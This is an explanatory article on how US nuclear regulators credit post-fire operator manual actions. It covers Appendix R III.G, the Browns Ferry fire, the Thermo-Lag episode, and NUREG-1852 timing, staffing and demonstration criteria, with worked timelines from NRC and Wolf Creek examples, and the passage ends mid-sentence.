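# Crediting operator manual actions in nuclear plants: time available, time required and proof of reliability

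## Why some plants rely on people instead of fire barriers

In US nuclear regulation, an operator manual action is a task that plant operators carry out by hand, outside the main control room, to keep a reactor safe after a fire. For example, an operator might walk to a valve that has closed because fire damaged its cable, and open it with a handwheel. Many US plants take credit for such actions, meaning that they rely on them in the safety case they show to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects them. Tests and calculations can justify credit for a wall or a pump, but it is harder to show that people will act reliably. The plant's license holder (the licensee) has to show that whoever is on shift will get to the valve in time.

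### What has to keep working

Control rods end a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and at first gives off several percent of the heat the reactor made at full power. Water must carry that heat away. If the water level falls below the top of the fuel for long, the fuel can overheat and melt. So the plant still needs pumps, valves, electric power and reliable instruments after shutdown. It must first reach hot shutdown, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling.

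Designers protect against the loss of a pump or valve by installing redundant trains, which are duplicate sets of safety equipment that can each do the job alone. If each train fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand. The failures may not be independent in a fire, because the cables that both trains depend on run close together in some rooms. Fire can break a circuit, short it to ground, or connect it to a live wire (a "hot short"). A hot short can make equipment start, stop or move by itself, which engineers call spurious operation. One fire can therefore disable a pump in one train and close a valve in the other.

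### The Browns Ferry fire

This happened on March 22, 1975, at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, while two reactors were running at full power. Nuclear Engineering International gives a detailed account. Workers were checking for air leaks where cables passed through a wall between the reactor building and the cable spreading room, using a candle whose flame would bend in a draft. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam they had used as a seal. The fire burned from about 12:20 p.m. until 7:45 p.m., in part because plant staff thought water too risky and did not let the fire department use it until about 7 p.m. It damaged some 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related, and affected both trains. Lights on the control panels gave false indications. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and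 Unit 2 lost most of its own.

The operators lowered the pressure in Unit 1 so that a condensate booster pump, in a makeshift arrangement, could push water into it. The water over the fuel had dropped from about 16 feet to about 4. According to a later NRC analysis, they opened pressure relief valves manually to make this possible. The valves then failed closed, which cut off cooling until repairs restored it, and normal shutdown cooling began only at 9:10 the next morning. Manual action did bring the reactor to a safe shutdown, but it was improvised and failed partway through, so it would be a poor basis for a safety case.

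### What the fire rules require

NRC investigators concluded that the cables of the two trains were too close together for the trains to be independent. The rules that followed in 1980 include Appendix R, which applies to plants licensed to operate before January 1, 1979. Later plants have much the same requirements in their license conditions. CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors federal regulations, still included Appendix R in August 2026.

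The three paragraphs of section III.G treat manual actions differently, depending on where the trains are. A "fire area" is a part of the plant that fire barriers separate from the rest.

| Paragraph | Situation | Requirement | Manual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| III.G.1 | The two trains are in different fire areas | One train stays free of fire damage | Allowed, to run the undamaged train |
| III.G.2 | Both trains are in the same fire area | One of three listed protections | Not on the list; the licensee needs an exemption |
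| III.G.3 | Both trains are in the same fire area, without the III.G.2 protections | A separate means of shutdown, independent of that area, plus fire detection and a fixed suppression system | Allowed, under set conditions |

III.G.2 accepts these protections:

- a fire barrier with a 3-hour rating between the trains
- more than 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and an automatic suppression system
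- a fire barrier with a 1-hour rating around one train, plus fire detectors and an automatic suppression system

The drafters prescribed hardware because they did not think anyone could predict how a particular fire would start and spread. A 3-hour barrier is enough by itself because, according to the NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a notice proposing to amend these rules, a fire that burns in a nuclear plant for more than three hours with nobody intervening is "highly unlikely, if not incredible." A 1-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space must be combined with something to put the fire out.

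A manual action is acceptable under III.G.1 because the fire can reach only one train. The other is intact, and Appendix R never required its automatic functions to survive, so an operator who starts its pump by hand is using sound equipment in an ordinary way. A manual action is not acceptable under III.G.2 when neither train is protected, because the fire can reach both and the operator may have to undo damage to equipment the plant needs. The NRC's *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (2006) explains that if a licensee has protected one train by a listed method, III.G.2 is satisfied, and operators may use manual actions to deal with fire damage to the second.

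None of the three paragraphs lets a plant rely on repairs to reach hot shutdown. Operating a valve, switch or circuit breaker by hand does not count as a repair.

### Thermo-Lag and the unapproved actions

In the 1980s many licensees met III.G.2 with Thermo-Lag 330-1, a fire-barrier material they installed around cable trays and conduits as a 1-hour or 3-hour barrier. In the early 1990s the tests behind those ratings came into question, and the NRC found that the barriers would not protect the cables for the required times. It told plants to fix the barriers or find another way to comply. Its chairman, Ivan Selin, told Congress in March 1993 that "the basic standard has not changed," and in 1998 the agency issued orders to some licensees to make sure they finished the work.

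Inspectors who began a program of systematic checks in 2000 found that many licensees had neither upgraded the Thermo-Lag nor moved the trains apart. Some had relied on manual actions instead, without asking the NRC. According to the NRC staff's 2003 *Rulemaking Plan on Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*, many seem to have justified this with a standard license condition that lets a plant change its fire program without approval, provided the change does not harm its ability to shut down safely. Others argued that III.G.1 covered them, or that III.G.2 does not forbid manual actions.

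Some of these arrangements were poor. The NRC's *The Use of Manual Operator Actions*, a lesson for its inspectors, describes a licensee that planned to start a second charging pump (which adds water to the reactor's cooling system) by hand if a fire disabled the first. But the control cables of both pumps ran unprotected and near each other in several fire areas, so a fire that disabled one pump would have disabled the other. The lesson compares Browns Ferry before its fire with plants that leave cables unprotected and rely on operators to respond afterward.

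The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected in January 2002 that nothing in the rules prohibited the practice. The NRC replied in May with the letter *Use of Manual Actions to Achieve Safe Shutdown for Fire Events* (2002). It agreed that the rules do not ban manual actions in general. But manual actions are not among the protections listed in III.G.2, so a licensee needs an exemption before using them in place of a listed protection. Inspectors had seen such actions in the past without challenging them, but that did not count as approval.

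The two sides met on June 20, 2002. According to the meeting summary by the NRC's project manager (Birmingham, 2002), an industry survey found that most plants were using manual actions for redundant trains without exemptions. The Institute had some interest in this finding, since a widespread practice is awkward to punish. But the finding was also an admission, and the NRC staff accepted it. They declined to suspend inspections or enforcement, but said that violations would concern actions that could not work and would not focus on whether workable ones had prior approval.

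The NRC staff speculated in 2003 that Thermo-Lag led to most of the unapproved manual actions, but the industry's representative had said at the June meeting that the practice was already prevalent before the trouble with Thermo-Lag. If so, that trouble exposed the practice more than it caused it.

Apart from the legal question, replacing a rated barrier with human performance can raise risk. Risk calculations usually assume that the barrier holds until the fire exceeds its test conditions, whereas people always have some probability of failing. This comparison somewhat favors the barrier, because a rated barrier may not perform as rated, as Thermo-Lag showed. The NRC nevertheless wrote in 2005 that experience inside and outside the nuclear industry "clearly indicates" that human reliability does not approach that of a 3-hour barrier when either is the only line of defense. It did not conclude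 that plants should give up manual actions. In its 2003 plan, the staff considered the added risk minimal where the actions were feasible, but worried, based on a few inspection findings, that some were not.

### NUREG-1852 and its terms

The NRC proposed adding manual actions to III.G.2 as a fourth option, withdrew the proposal in 2006, and went back to judging exemption requests one by one. In October 2007 it published criteria for its reviewers in NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*. The report was prepared by A. Kolaczkowski of Science Applications International Corporation, J. Forester of Sandia National Laboratories, and five NRC staff members, including P. Qualls, who had been the contact for the May 2002 letter. They wrote primarily for NRC staff who review exemption requests, but expected licensees to find the criteria useful in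 preparing them. An action that meets the criteria does not by itself put a plant in compliance. The NRC also looks for defense in depth, meaning further layers of protection such as detectors and automatic suppression.

In NUREG-1852, an "action" includes diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, fetching tools and procedures, walking to the equipment, working on it, and checking that the work had the desired effect. "Operator manual actions" are the actions that operators take outside the main control room to reach and maintain hot shutdown after a fire. The term excludes repairs and the steps a crew takes to abandon the control room.

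Operator manual actions are either preventive or reactive. Operators take a preventive action once they have confirmed a fire and entered the fire procedure, without further diagnosis, to guard against damage that may not occur. For example, they might open a circuit breaker so that a damaged cable cannot start a pump. They take a reactive action in response to an unwanted change that has already happened. If a valve has closed by itself, for example, someone must notice, work out what is wrong, and reopen it.

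Reactive actions require more of operators and instruments. The inspectors' lesson gives the example of a falling water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in one common type of reactor. A valve may have closed, a pump may have stopped, a relief valve may have opened, or the plant may be losing steam and cooling down. With only the minimum set of gauges, an operator cannot tell which of these has happened or which valve has closed, and the fire may have damaged the instruments that would show it.

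The success of either type of action depends on whether operators can complete it in time. The time available runs from the cue for the action to the point when harm would occur if nobody acted. The time required is how long operators need to diagnose the problem, carry out the action and confirm its effect. A licensee measures the time required in a demonstration, by timing a real crew as it performs the action under conditions as close to a real fire as is safe.

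An action is feasible if analysis and demonstration show that operators can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can also repeat it dependably within that time, under varying conditions, "with a high success rate." In the NRC's example, a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. To get credit for an action, a plant must show both, because the crew that performs the demonstration may not be the crew on duty when a fire starts.

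The example of one success in three also shows how little a single successful demonstration proves. If an action fails two times out of three, a licensee that tries it once still has a one-in-three chance of seeing it succeed.

The definition gives no figure for a "high" success rate. This fits the deterministic approach of NUREG-1852, in which an action must meet fixed criteria and nobody has to calculate a probability. A licensee may use human reliability analysis to estimate such probabilities as an aid, but the NRC neither requires nor expects it. The case for reliability instead depends heavily on the time margin, which is extra time added to the demonstrated time. The two together must fit within the time available. The margin has to cover slower crews, a worse fire than the one in the exercise, and the mistakes people make and then correct.

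## Comparing the time available with the time required

In an appendix to NUREG-1852, the NRC marks four points on a timeline:

| Point | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T0 | The first sign of a fire, such as an alarm or a report from an operator on rounds |
| T1 | The crew has confirmed the fire and knows where it is |
| T2 | Operators have completed the action and confirmed that it worked |
| T3 | The time available has run out |

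The fire may have burned unnoticed before T0. After T1, the control room has to find the right fire plan, call out the fire brigade, and reach and instruct the operators who will act. Those operators use the remaining time until T2 to do everything from fetching their tools to confirming the result. T1 and T2 come from a demonstration, as the next section explains, and T3 is calculated.

With all times counted from T0, the two tests are:

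- The action is feasible if T2 ≤ T3.
- The action is reliable if T2 + time margin ≤ T3.

Suppose a fire threatens the cables of a reactor's power-operated relief valves. If these valves open and stay open, the reactor loses cooling water. An operator can prevent this by pulling the valves' fuses. In an example the NRC gave a panel of experts, the crew needs 5 minutes to detect and locate the fire and another 4 to instruct the operator, walk to the cabinet, pull the fuses and report back, so T2 is 9 minutes. If T3 is 20 minutes, the action is feasible with 11 minutes to spare, and it passes the reliability test if the required margin is 11 minutes or less.

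An action that passes the reliability test must also pass the feasibility test, so a licensee may do both in one calculation. Before calling an action feasible, the licensee has to consider how wrong its estimate of the time available might be, and before calling the action reliable, it also has to consider how much longer a crew might take in a real fire. These uncertainties overlap because the margin also has to cover a fire worse than assumed. A reviewer therefore has to check that the licensee has allowed for a fast-growing fire, either by shortening T3 or by lengthening the margin.

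### Calculating the time available

T3 depends on how soon the fire damages the equipment and how long the plant can then go without it. Engineers find the second of these times with a thermal-hydraulic analysis, which calculates how temperatures, pressures and water levels change. They assume that a particular pump has stopped or a particular valve has opened, and calculate how long it takes for some quantity to reach a limit it must not pass.

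Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014), which applies the NRC's method to a plant in Kansas, gives several such limits. If fire damage opens three of the valves that release steam from the steam generators, the reactor can tolerate the steam loss for at least 200 minutes. If the letdown line, which draws water out of the reactor's cooling system, stays open while steam also escapes through such valves, the limit is 50 minutes. Fire damage could also start the containment spray, which showers water into the building around the reactor. After 60 minutes, the tank that feeds the spray would hold less water than the plant needs for cold shutdown.

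Analysts cannot consider failures only one at a time, as the 50-minute limit shows. The plant's analysis found that open steam valves alone required no action to keep the reactor in a safe, hot condition, but they shortened the time available to close the letdown line. If one fire can cause both failures, the licensee has to calculate T3 for the combination.

How soon a fire will cause damage is harder to estimate. A fire in energized switchgear can destroy equipment almost at once, while a smoldering cable may do no damage for some time. The timing also depends on where the fire starts, how air moves through the room, how quickly the detectors respond, and whether someone has left combustible material there. The NRC accepts at least two ways of dealing with this uncertainty.

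A licensee can make a bounding estimate, which the NRC calls "nonmechanistic" because it does not model how the fire spreads. The estimate assumes that the fire immediately disables everything in the location but is detected late, which delays the operators' response. A real fire is unlikely to be that bad, so the true time available should be longer than the estimate. Alternatively, the licensee can model particular fires and calculate when each would damage the equipment. This gives a more realistic T3, closer to a best estimate, but the licensee must then account for each uncertainty.

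In the appendix with the timeline, the NRC asks for the most conservative T3, generally the shortest, because an overestimate could make an unworkable action look workable. But in the main text it also accepts a realistic estimate that accounts for the uncertainties about the fire. The appendix is only an illustration that licensees need not follow, so in practice they can use either approach.

The size of T3 also determines how much analysis an action needs. If several hours are available, the action is simple and the fire is not unusually difficult to put out, the NRC expects a short justification. The action may not need its own demonstration if a more demanding one covers it. If tens of minutes at most are available and the action is complicated, the licensee has to examine every criterion closely. The NRC concedes that a deterministic evaluation may be impossible in such cases. Such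 an evaluation can only give a pass or a fail, and neither is well supported when the uncertainties are as large as the time left over.

### When the action looks too slow

If a licensee's bounding estimate of the time available is 20 minutes and its crew takes 25, the action fails the feasibility test, but this may be because the estimate is pessimistic. The NRC allows the licensee to argue that without the pessimistic assumptions the time available would exceed 25 minutes. The licensee has to explain how each assumption shortens the estimate. If it is hard to tell by how much, the licensee may have to do further calculations, in effect replacing the bounding estimate with a realistic one.

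A licensee that began with a realistic estimate cannot argue this way, because it has no pessimistic assumptions to remove. It can try to shorten the action instead. Operators might take a different route, use tools stored at the equipment, or divide the work among more people. The crew then has to demonstrate the changed action. If the action still takes too long, the licensee should protect the equipment by other means, such as a fire barrier with detectors and automatic suppression.

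The NRC lets licensees use the same argument about pessimistic assumptions when an action is feasible but the time available does not cover the full margin. This is reasonable, but licensees could count the same minutes twice. In the example above, suppose a realistic calculation raises the time available from 20 minutes to 30. The crew needs 25 minutes, so 5 of the 10 added minutes go to making the action feasible and only 5 are left for the margin. A licensee cannot use all 10 to show that the action is feasible and then cite the "conservative" estimate again as evidence that it is reliable.

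### Where the clock starts

For a reactive action, the harm begins when the equipment fails, which may be before the crew has located the fire or long afterward. The NRC tells analysts to find the moment of failure that would leave operators the least time, and to measure the time available from that moment. A fire can damage a cable at any time, so a licensee that assumed a more favorable moment would have justified the action only for fires that cause the failure at that moment.

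A failure is often most serious when it happens early. Feedwater, for example, removes heat from the reactor through the steam generators, and losing it early is generally more serious than losing it after a period of successful cooling, when the fuel gives off less heat. But a later failure can also be worse. An emergency diesel generator that loses its cooling water while running under load could fail in 3 minutes, whereas if the water stops before the diesel is needed, operators would probably keep it from running and so save it for later.

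The relief valves described above also illustrate a reactive action. Suppose the crew locates the fire after 5 minutes and the valves open 2 minutes later. Recognizing that they are open and contacting an operator takes 1.5 minutes, and reaching the cabinet, pulling the fuses and checking the result takes another 3 minutes. The time required is 4.5 minutes, which excludes locating the fire because the crew finished that before the valves opened. If the valves had opened during those first 5 minutes, the crew would have had to handle both problems at once, and the work of locating the fire would have counted toward the time required. Some of the experts thought it should count in either case, because what a crew has just been doing affects how quickly it notices something else.

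The 4.5 minutes are counted from the opening of the valves, but a footnote elsewhere in NUREG-1852 sets time zero at the first detection of the fire, even for reactive actions. Either starting point works if the licensee counts both the action and the limit from it. Counted from the first detection, the valves open at minute 7, the operator finishes at minute 11.5, and T3 also moves 7 minutes later, so the time to spare is the same.

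The fire itself is the signal to begin a preventive action, so preventive actions appear simpler than reactive ones. A draft guide that the NRC issued in February 2005, for the rule it later withdrew, called preventive actions "event-based" and reactive actions "symptom-based." However, operators may not finish a preventive action before the fire damages the equipment. For example, an operator sent to cut the power to an open valve, so that it stays open, may find that it has already closed.

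Where this could reasonably happen, the NRC wants the licensee to measure the time available from the earliest moment the fire could affect the equipment, and to add to the time required any steps operators would need to find and undo the damage. The experts noted that plant procedures for preventive actions generally include such steps already, so a demonstration that omits them covers only the case in which prevention succeeds. Including them overestimates the time required in that case, which the experts accepted.

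Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation starts timing even earlier, when the fire ignites, and assumes that the equipment fails at the same instant. It calls this more conservative than the NRC's method, and notes that the type of cable it uses would not fail immediately in a fire. Starting at ignition adds 1 to 6 minutes of detection time in the areas discussed below. However, the NRC's bounding estimate also assumes immediate damage and late detection, so the difference is partly in where the minutes before detection are counted. The NRC's method would subtract them from the time available, while the plant adds them to the time required.

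### Several actions and several limits

Most fires call for more than one action. If two operators can work independently, both are done when the slower one finishes. The times add up if one operator cannot start until the other is done, or if one person has to go from place to place. The timeline has to show which actions must follow others, because a licensee that treated them all as simultaneous would underestimate T2.

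The actions may also have different time limits. A licensee can compare the whole set with one T3 and one margin, or give each action its own T3 and margin. Either way, operators must finish each action before its own limit, and the set must bring the plant to hot shutdown and keep it there. A licensee can also use one timeline that covers the worst of many fires, or separate timelines for different fires or locations. One timeline is less work, but it can make an action look too slow by combining the worst features of fires that would never occur together.

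Three fire areas at the Kansas plant show how the additions work. All figures are in minutes.

| Fire area | Detection | Diagnosis | Actions | Uncertainty | Total | Available | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable chase | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 60 | 33 |
| Lower cable spreading room | 1 | 7 | 21 | 13 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Auxiliary building corridor | 4 | 7 | 27 | 26 | 64 | 200 | 136 |

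NUREG-1852 uses "time margin" for what the table lists in the "uncertainty" column. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation uses the term for the last column, the minutes that remain after it has allowed for uncertainty. The action in the cable chase therefore has a margin of 8 minutes in the NRC's sense and 33 minutes in Wolf Creek's.

Detection takes longest in the cable chase, the smallest of the three spaces. It is 12 feet square and has a single smoke detector, which the plant expects to respond within a minute. One alarm does not confirm a fire, so the plant allows another 5 minutes for someone to go and look. The other two spaces have more detectors, and several alarms together count as confirmation.

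The cable spreading room has two actions with different time limits. An operator must open a circuit breaker within 60 minutes to stop the containment spray. The same operator must close an air valve in another building within 50 minutes, so that the letdown and pressurizer spray valves close. Control room staff decide the order at the time, and the plant assumes the worse case, in which the air valve comes second. Opening the breaker takes 6 minutes. The air valve takes 15, which includes 3 for returning to the control room after the first action, 9 for fetching a ladder, reaching the valve and closing it, and 3 for the other valves to close after they lose their air supply. The operator has nothing to do in those last 3 minutes, but the action is not complete until the valves have closed.

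The reverse order would also take about 42 minutes, but the limit would be 60 minutes, leaving about 18 minutes instead of 8. Because the plant assumes the worse order, it does not have to show that the control room would always choose the better one.

The plant's written feasibility test is looser than the NRC's because it compares the time available with only the time needed to carry out the action, leaving out detection and diagnosis. This makes no difference in the three areas above, where the total times include detection and diagnosis and still fit within the time available. But if the time available were short enough, an action could pass the plant's test and fail the NRC's.

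### The cooling-water example

The most detailed timeline in NUREG-1852 concerns a component cooling water system, which carries heat away from pumps and other equipment. Of its two trains, A is running and B is on standby. The fire in this example could disable all of train A and move train B's valves, but it cannot reach train B's pump. The plan is to switch to train B, cut the power to three of its valves so that they stay in position, and separate it from train A.

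This takes two operators outside the control room. Operator 1 works in two rooms of electrical switchgear, and operator 2 works in the room that houses train B. The NRC assumed the following times for a demonstration, in minutes:

| Step | What happens | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew detects and locates the fire | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Both operators reach the control room and get the procedure and instructions | 3 | 8 |
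| 3 | They go to their separate locations and call in by radio | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | The control room starts train B, shuts down train A, locks train A's pump off, and tells operator 1 to go ahead | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | Operator 1 pulls three breakers to cut power to train B's valves; the control room checks that train B is still working and tells operator 2 to go ahead | 3 | 16 |
| 6 | Operator 2 closes by hand the valve that connects the two trains, and reports | 4 | 20 |
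| 7 | Operator 1 goes to the other switchgear room, opens the breaker for train A's pump, and reports | 3 | 23 |
| 8 | The control room checks the whole arrangement and releases the operators | 1 | 24 |

T1 is therefore 5 minutes and T2 is 24. The operators reach their posts at minute 12, halfway through, so timing only the work on breakers and valves would miss at least half of the time required.

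Most of the steps must be done in sequence. The control room does not switch trains until both operators are in place, and operator 2 does not close the connecting valve until the control room has seen train B working with its valves fixed in position. Closing it earlier could cut train B off from train A before anyone knew that train B could do the job alone.

Steps 6 and 7 are an exception. In the NRC's description, operator 1 goes to the other switchgear room while operator 2 is closing the valve, so their 4 and 3 minutes should overlap and the sequence should end at minute 21. The timeline instead adds the two times and reaches 24, and the NRC gives no reason. If this is an error, it is a safe one because it overstates the time required, but a licensee with only 22 minutes available would have reason to check it.

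The example has no T3, because the NRC wrote it to help its experts judge how much longer each step might take in a real fire. If the limit were 30 minutes, the 24-minute sequence would be feasible and leave 6 minutes for a margin.

In a variant of the example, the fire closes three of train B's valves before operator 1 pulls the breakers in step 5. Operator 1 then has to go to the valves, reopen them, restore the flow and tell the control room. This adds 12 minutes, so step 5 ends at minute 28 instead of minute 16. Operator 2 then closes the connecting valve in 4 minutes, and the timeline ends at minute 32.

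The 32-minute timeline omits steps 7 and 8 because the experts were running out of time and expected those steps to have little effect. The closed valves add 12 minutes to the original 24, and omitting the two steps removes 4. Comparing 24 minutes with 32 therefore understates the delay. With all eight steps in both timelines, the closed valves lengthen the sequence from 24 minutes to 36, an increase of 50%.

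With a limit of 30 minutes, the plant would now fail the feasibility test, even with the shortened timeline and no margin. The limit might also be less than 30 minutes, because the licensee would have to count from the earliest moment the fire could have closed the valves.

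## Staffing, equipment and the timed demonstration

The 24-minute timeline for the cooling-water system assumes that two operators are free when the control room calls them, that their radios work, and that the valve between the trains will turn. If any assumption is wrong, the estimate is invalid. The NRC therefore asks a licensee to show that the supporting conditions hold, and then to test them together in a timed demonstration. Each condition applies only as far as it is relevant to the action. For example, someone who opens a circuit breaker in a clean, well-lit room needs no breathing apparatus.

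### The route and the workplace

An operator has to reach the equipment, work there and get out. Smoke may fill the stairwell on the planned route, or water from sprinklers may cover the floor in front of the electrical cabinet the operator has to open. The NRC wants licensees to consider radiation, lighting, heat, humidity, smoke, toxic gas and noise along the whole route. The way out matters for the operator's safety, even though the action is finished.

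Licensees must provide the emergency lighting required by the fire rules and keep radiation doses within the ordinary limits for plant workers. The NRC justified using these limits by treating fires as part of normal operation, but the owners of boiling-water reactors objected. They estimated that a typical fire area has a fire once in 100 years, that one in ten of these fires is severe, and that one in ten severe fires escapes suppression. A fire requiring manual actions would then occur in a given area about once in 10,000 years, so the owners wanted to use the limit for accidents instead. The NRC replied that the classification depends on how often fires start, regardless of what happens afterward.

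Smoke is harder to plan for because nobody can predict where it will go. If it could significantly reduce visibility, the NRC would generally refuse credit. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked how far from a fire licensees should assume that smoke travels, and the NRC answered that this depends on the plant. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, argued that thick smoke shows how hard it is to allow for all the conditions of a fire. The NRC replied that a licensee gets no credit unless it expects conditions to permit the action, and that extra time covers the remaining uncertainty. Extra time helps an operator slowed by thin smoke but not one who cannot get through, in which case the plant's safety depends on the licensee's prediction.

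### Equipment that still works after the fire

The equipment and whatever it depends on must be undamaged and within reach. A switch is useless without electric power and an intact cable to the pump it controls. Some valves need air from a nearby tank. The fire could also affect the lock on a security door, so the licensee has to consider other routes.

On July 26, 1991, the licensee of Washington Nuclear Plant Unit 2 found that a control-room fire could cause hot shorts in the wiring of motor-operated valves that the plant needed to shut down and stay safe. The NRC warned other plants the following February in Information Notice 92-18.

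A motor-operated valve has an electric motor and usually a handwheel as a backup. A limit switch stops the motor when the valve reaches the end of its travel, and a torque switch stops it when it pushes too hard. A hot short can feed current to the motor and bypass both switches. The motor then keeps forcing the valve against its seat and may damage it so badly that nobody can turn it by hand.

NUREG-1852 concentrates on a different device, the thermal overload protection, which cuts off a motor that draws too much current. Some plants bypass this device to keep it from stopping a valve in an emergency, but then a hot short can keep an abnormal current flowing. If the device is working, the hot short can trip it and leave the valve without power. The Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that the industry's main concern was the torque and limit switches. The NRC said only that its discussion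 illustrated the kinds of equipment problems to consider.

A demonstration would not reveal this kind of damage, because the crew would turn an undamaged valve and finish on time. Extra time would not help in a real fire, because the operator could not turn the damaged valve. The licensee has to rule out the damage separately, by examining the circuits and the valve.

An information notice requires no action or written reply. NECN's *Nuclear Power Plant Never Addressed 1992 Safety Advisory* reports that operators of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts admitted more than two decades later that they had not acted on a 1992 notice. They stationed workers at two locations to watch for fire until the plant corrected the problem.

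Some licensees planned to send operators into the burned area once the fire was out to turn valves by hand. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the NRC had accepted waits of 30 minutes at one plant and an hour or more at others. The Tennessee Valley Authority asked for a standard figure and suggested that one hour had been the custom. The NRC declined to give one because nobody can consistently predict a fire's effects. It generally gives no credit for actions in places exposed to the fire. A licensee that wants an exception should make a different kind of request that considers the particular fire and its risk.

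### Instruments that agree because they share a fault

Operators may need instruments to show which action to take, guide them while they take it, and confirm that it worked. After industry objections, the NRC agreed that an action such as pulling out a circuit breaker needs no further indication, because operators can see that they have done it.

Some failures are easy to miss. When a valve closes by itself, the only sign in the control room may be one small light going out and another coming on, with no alarm. The NRC suggests posting an operator at such equipment or adding a reminder to the procedure to check it often.

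False readings are more dangerous when they look normal. In one common type of reactor, the control room displays the pressure of the cooling water and its "subcooling," which is how far the water is below its boiling point. The instruments calculate subcooling partly from the pressure signal. If a fire makes that signal too high, the calculated subcooling will also be too high, because water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. The water then looks safely below boiling on both displays, and an operator who checks one against the other will find that they agree.

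Two gauges are no better than one if they use the same signal, and a shared power supply can cause a similar problem. The NRC wants operators to have other instruments that the same fault would not affect, or a colleague who can go and look at the equipment.

Forester and Kolaczkowski (2003), in *Risk Insights Related to Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*, gave the NRC similar advice four years before they helped write NUREG-1852. They thought operators would probably recognize an obvious fault, such as a needle that jumps off the scale, though the fault might delay them. If the fault is not obvious, they advised analysts to assume that the crew will believe the reading and act on it. For example, a false high-temperature alarm could lead operators to shut down a working pump that supplies water to the steam generators.

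### Radios, tools and protective gear

Communication matters most when one person has to wait for another. In the cooling-water example, operator 2 must wait for the control room's order before closing the connecting valve. If the radio fails, the time available can run out even though operator 2 is in place and the valve works.

Noise and breathing apparatus can also make it hard to talk. Forester and Kolaczkowski gave a rule of thumb that no form of communication is reliable when people are wearing breathing apparatus. The NRC is slightly more lenient in NUREG-1852, which allows credit for talking through the apparatus if trained people have shown that they can do it. The NRC also accepts using messengers or walking to a clear area to talk, but the licensee has to count the time this takes.

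The draft of NUREG-1852 also asked licensees to show that a fire would not cause electrical interference with communications. The boiling-water reactor owners said no method existed for showing this. The NRC removed the reference to interference but still expects a means of communication to survive the fire if the action needs one.

Many actions depend on simple tools such as keys, flashlights, ladders, and devices for turning stiff handwheels. At Wolf Creek, the 9 minutes for reaching and closing the air valve include fetching a ladder, so the operator would need longer if the ladder were missing. The NRC wants each tool to have a fixed place that its users know, and wants plant staff to check regularly that the tools are there.

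Protective gear must be easy to find, and it must work. If a mask does not seal against smoke, the operator may have to turn back. Even good gear slows people down, because masks restrict their view and gloves make their hands clumsy. Operators therefore have to practice the action in the gear they would wear, and the licensee has to count putting it on as part of the time required.

### Procedures and training

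Operators should not have to find and study an unfamiliar procedure during a fire. A written procedure must help them identify what the fire has done, direct them to the right action, and reduce confusion from conflicting signals. It must also describe where and how to do the work, unless any trained operator would know. Forester and Kolaczkowski cite "align the train" as an instruction that is too vague. They also warn that procedures may conflict, so that an action early in a fire makes a later one harder or inappropriate.

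The procedure for a reactive action has to name the signs that call for the action. These signs can appear at any time, even after the crew has passed the relevant step. The NRC therefore suggests that licensees consider making some instructions "continuous," so that they apply throughout the procedure.

Procedures and training should also deal with what the NRC calls "informal rules," the unwritten beliefs that staff hold about fires. The NRC's example is when to worry about water near electricity. At Browns Ferry, that worry kept the fire department from using water for hours.

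Everyone who might have to perform an action needs training in it. Because the same people will not always be on duty together, they should practice the other roles in the team as well as their own. Training should also prepare them for a fire that develops differently from the procedure's assumptions.

### Enough people on every shift

A fire can start at any hour, so every shift needs enough trained and qualified people to carry out the manual actions a fire could require. Those people should have no firefighting, control-room or security duties during the fire.

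Each shift needs enough operators for the most demanding fire. If one fire calls for two operators outside the control room and another calls for three, every shift needs three, in addition to the fire brigade and the control-room staff. Forester and Kolaczkowski warned against assuming daytime staffing, because fewer people work at night and support staff take time to arrive. They also pointed out that ten people might well perform five actions at once, but one person probably could not perform all five in the same time.

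The draft of NUREG-1852 required the operators who perform manual actions to be on site at all times. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that some actions are not needed for many hours, by which time the plant's emergency plan would have brought in more staff. The NRC agreed to count people who can arrive in time, but a licensee that relies on them should justify doing so. This change does not help with an action that must be complete in 20 or 30 minutes.

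The Institute also argued that an operator's other duties are irrelevant as long as the action is feasible and the operator is qualified. The NRC agreed that people in various jobs could perform manual actions, but insisted that their other duties must not interfere with those actions or take place at the same time.

This is because the fire that makes a manual action necessary also requires the fire brigade. Suppose operator 2 in the cooling-water example were also a brigade member. At minute 8, the control room would need this person in the train B room while the brigade leader needed the same person at the fire. Either the brigade would be one member short or nobody would close the valve. An operator with control-room duties would also be needed in two places, since manual actions take place outside the control room.

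An operator may serve on the fire brigade only if someone else on that shift is responsible for the manual actions. The NRC concedes that a separate operator may seem redundant when a brigade member could do the job. It cites no plant where a dual role caused a failure, and says only that one can conceive of situations in which it would. But a conflict between firefighting and manual actions is easy to foresee, and it would arise during the fires in which the plant most needs both jobs done.

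Operators may have other duties that do not interfere with the manual action. The NRC mentions helping with firefighting and dealing with injuries among the tasks staff may need to prepare for. This seems inconsistent with the ban on firefighting duties, unless it means help that an operator can give after finishing the manual action. The licensee must also show that no one would have more tasks than one person can handle.

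### From the first alarm to the confirmed result

According to Forester and Kolaczkowski, past risk analyses consistently showed that people's estimates of what operators can do are often too optimistic unless someone checks them in the plant. The NRC accordingly tells licensees not to rely on any manual action until a demonstration has matched the analysis. As far as is reasonable, the demonstration should cover the whole event:

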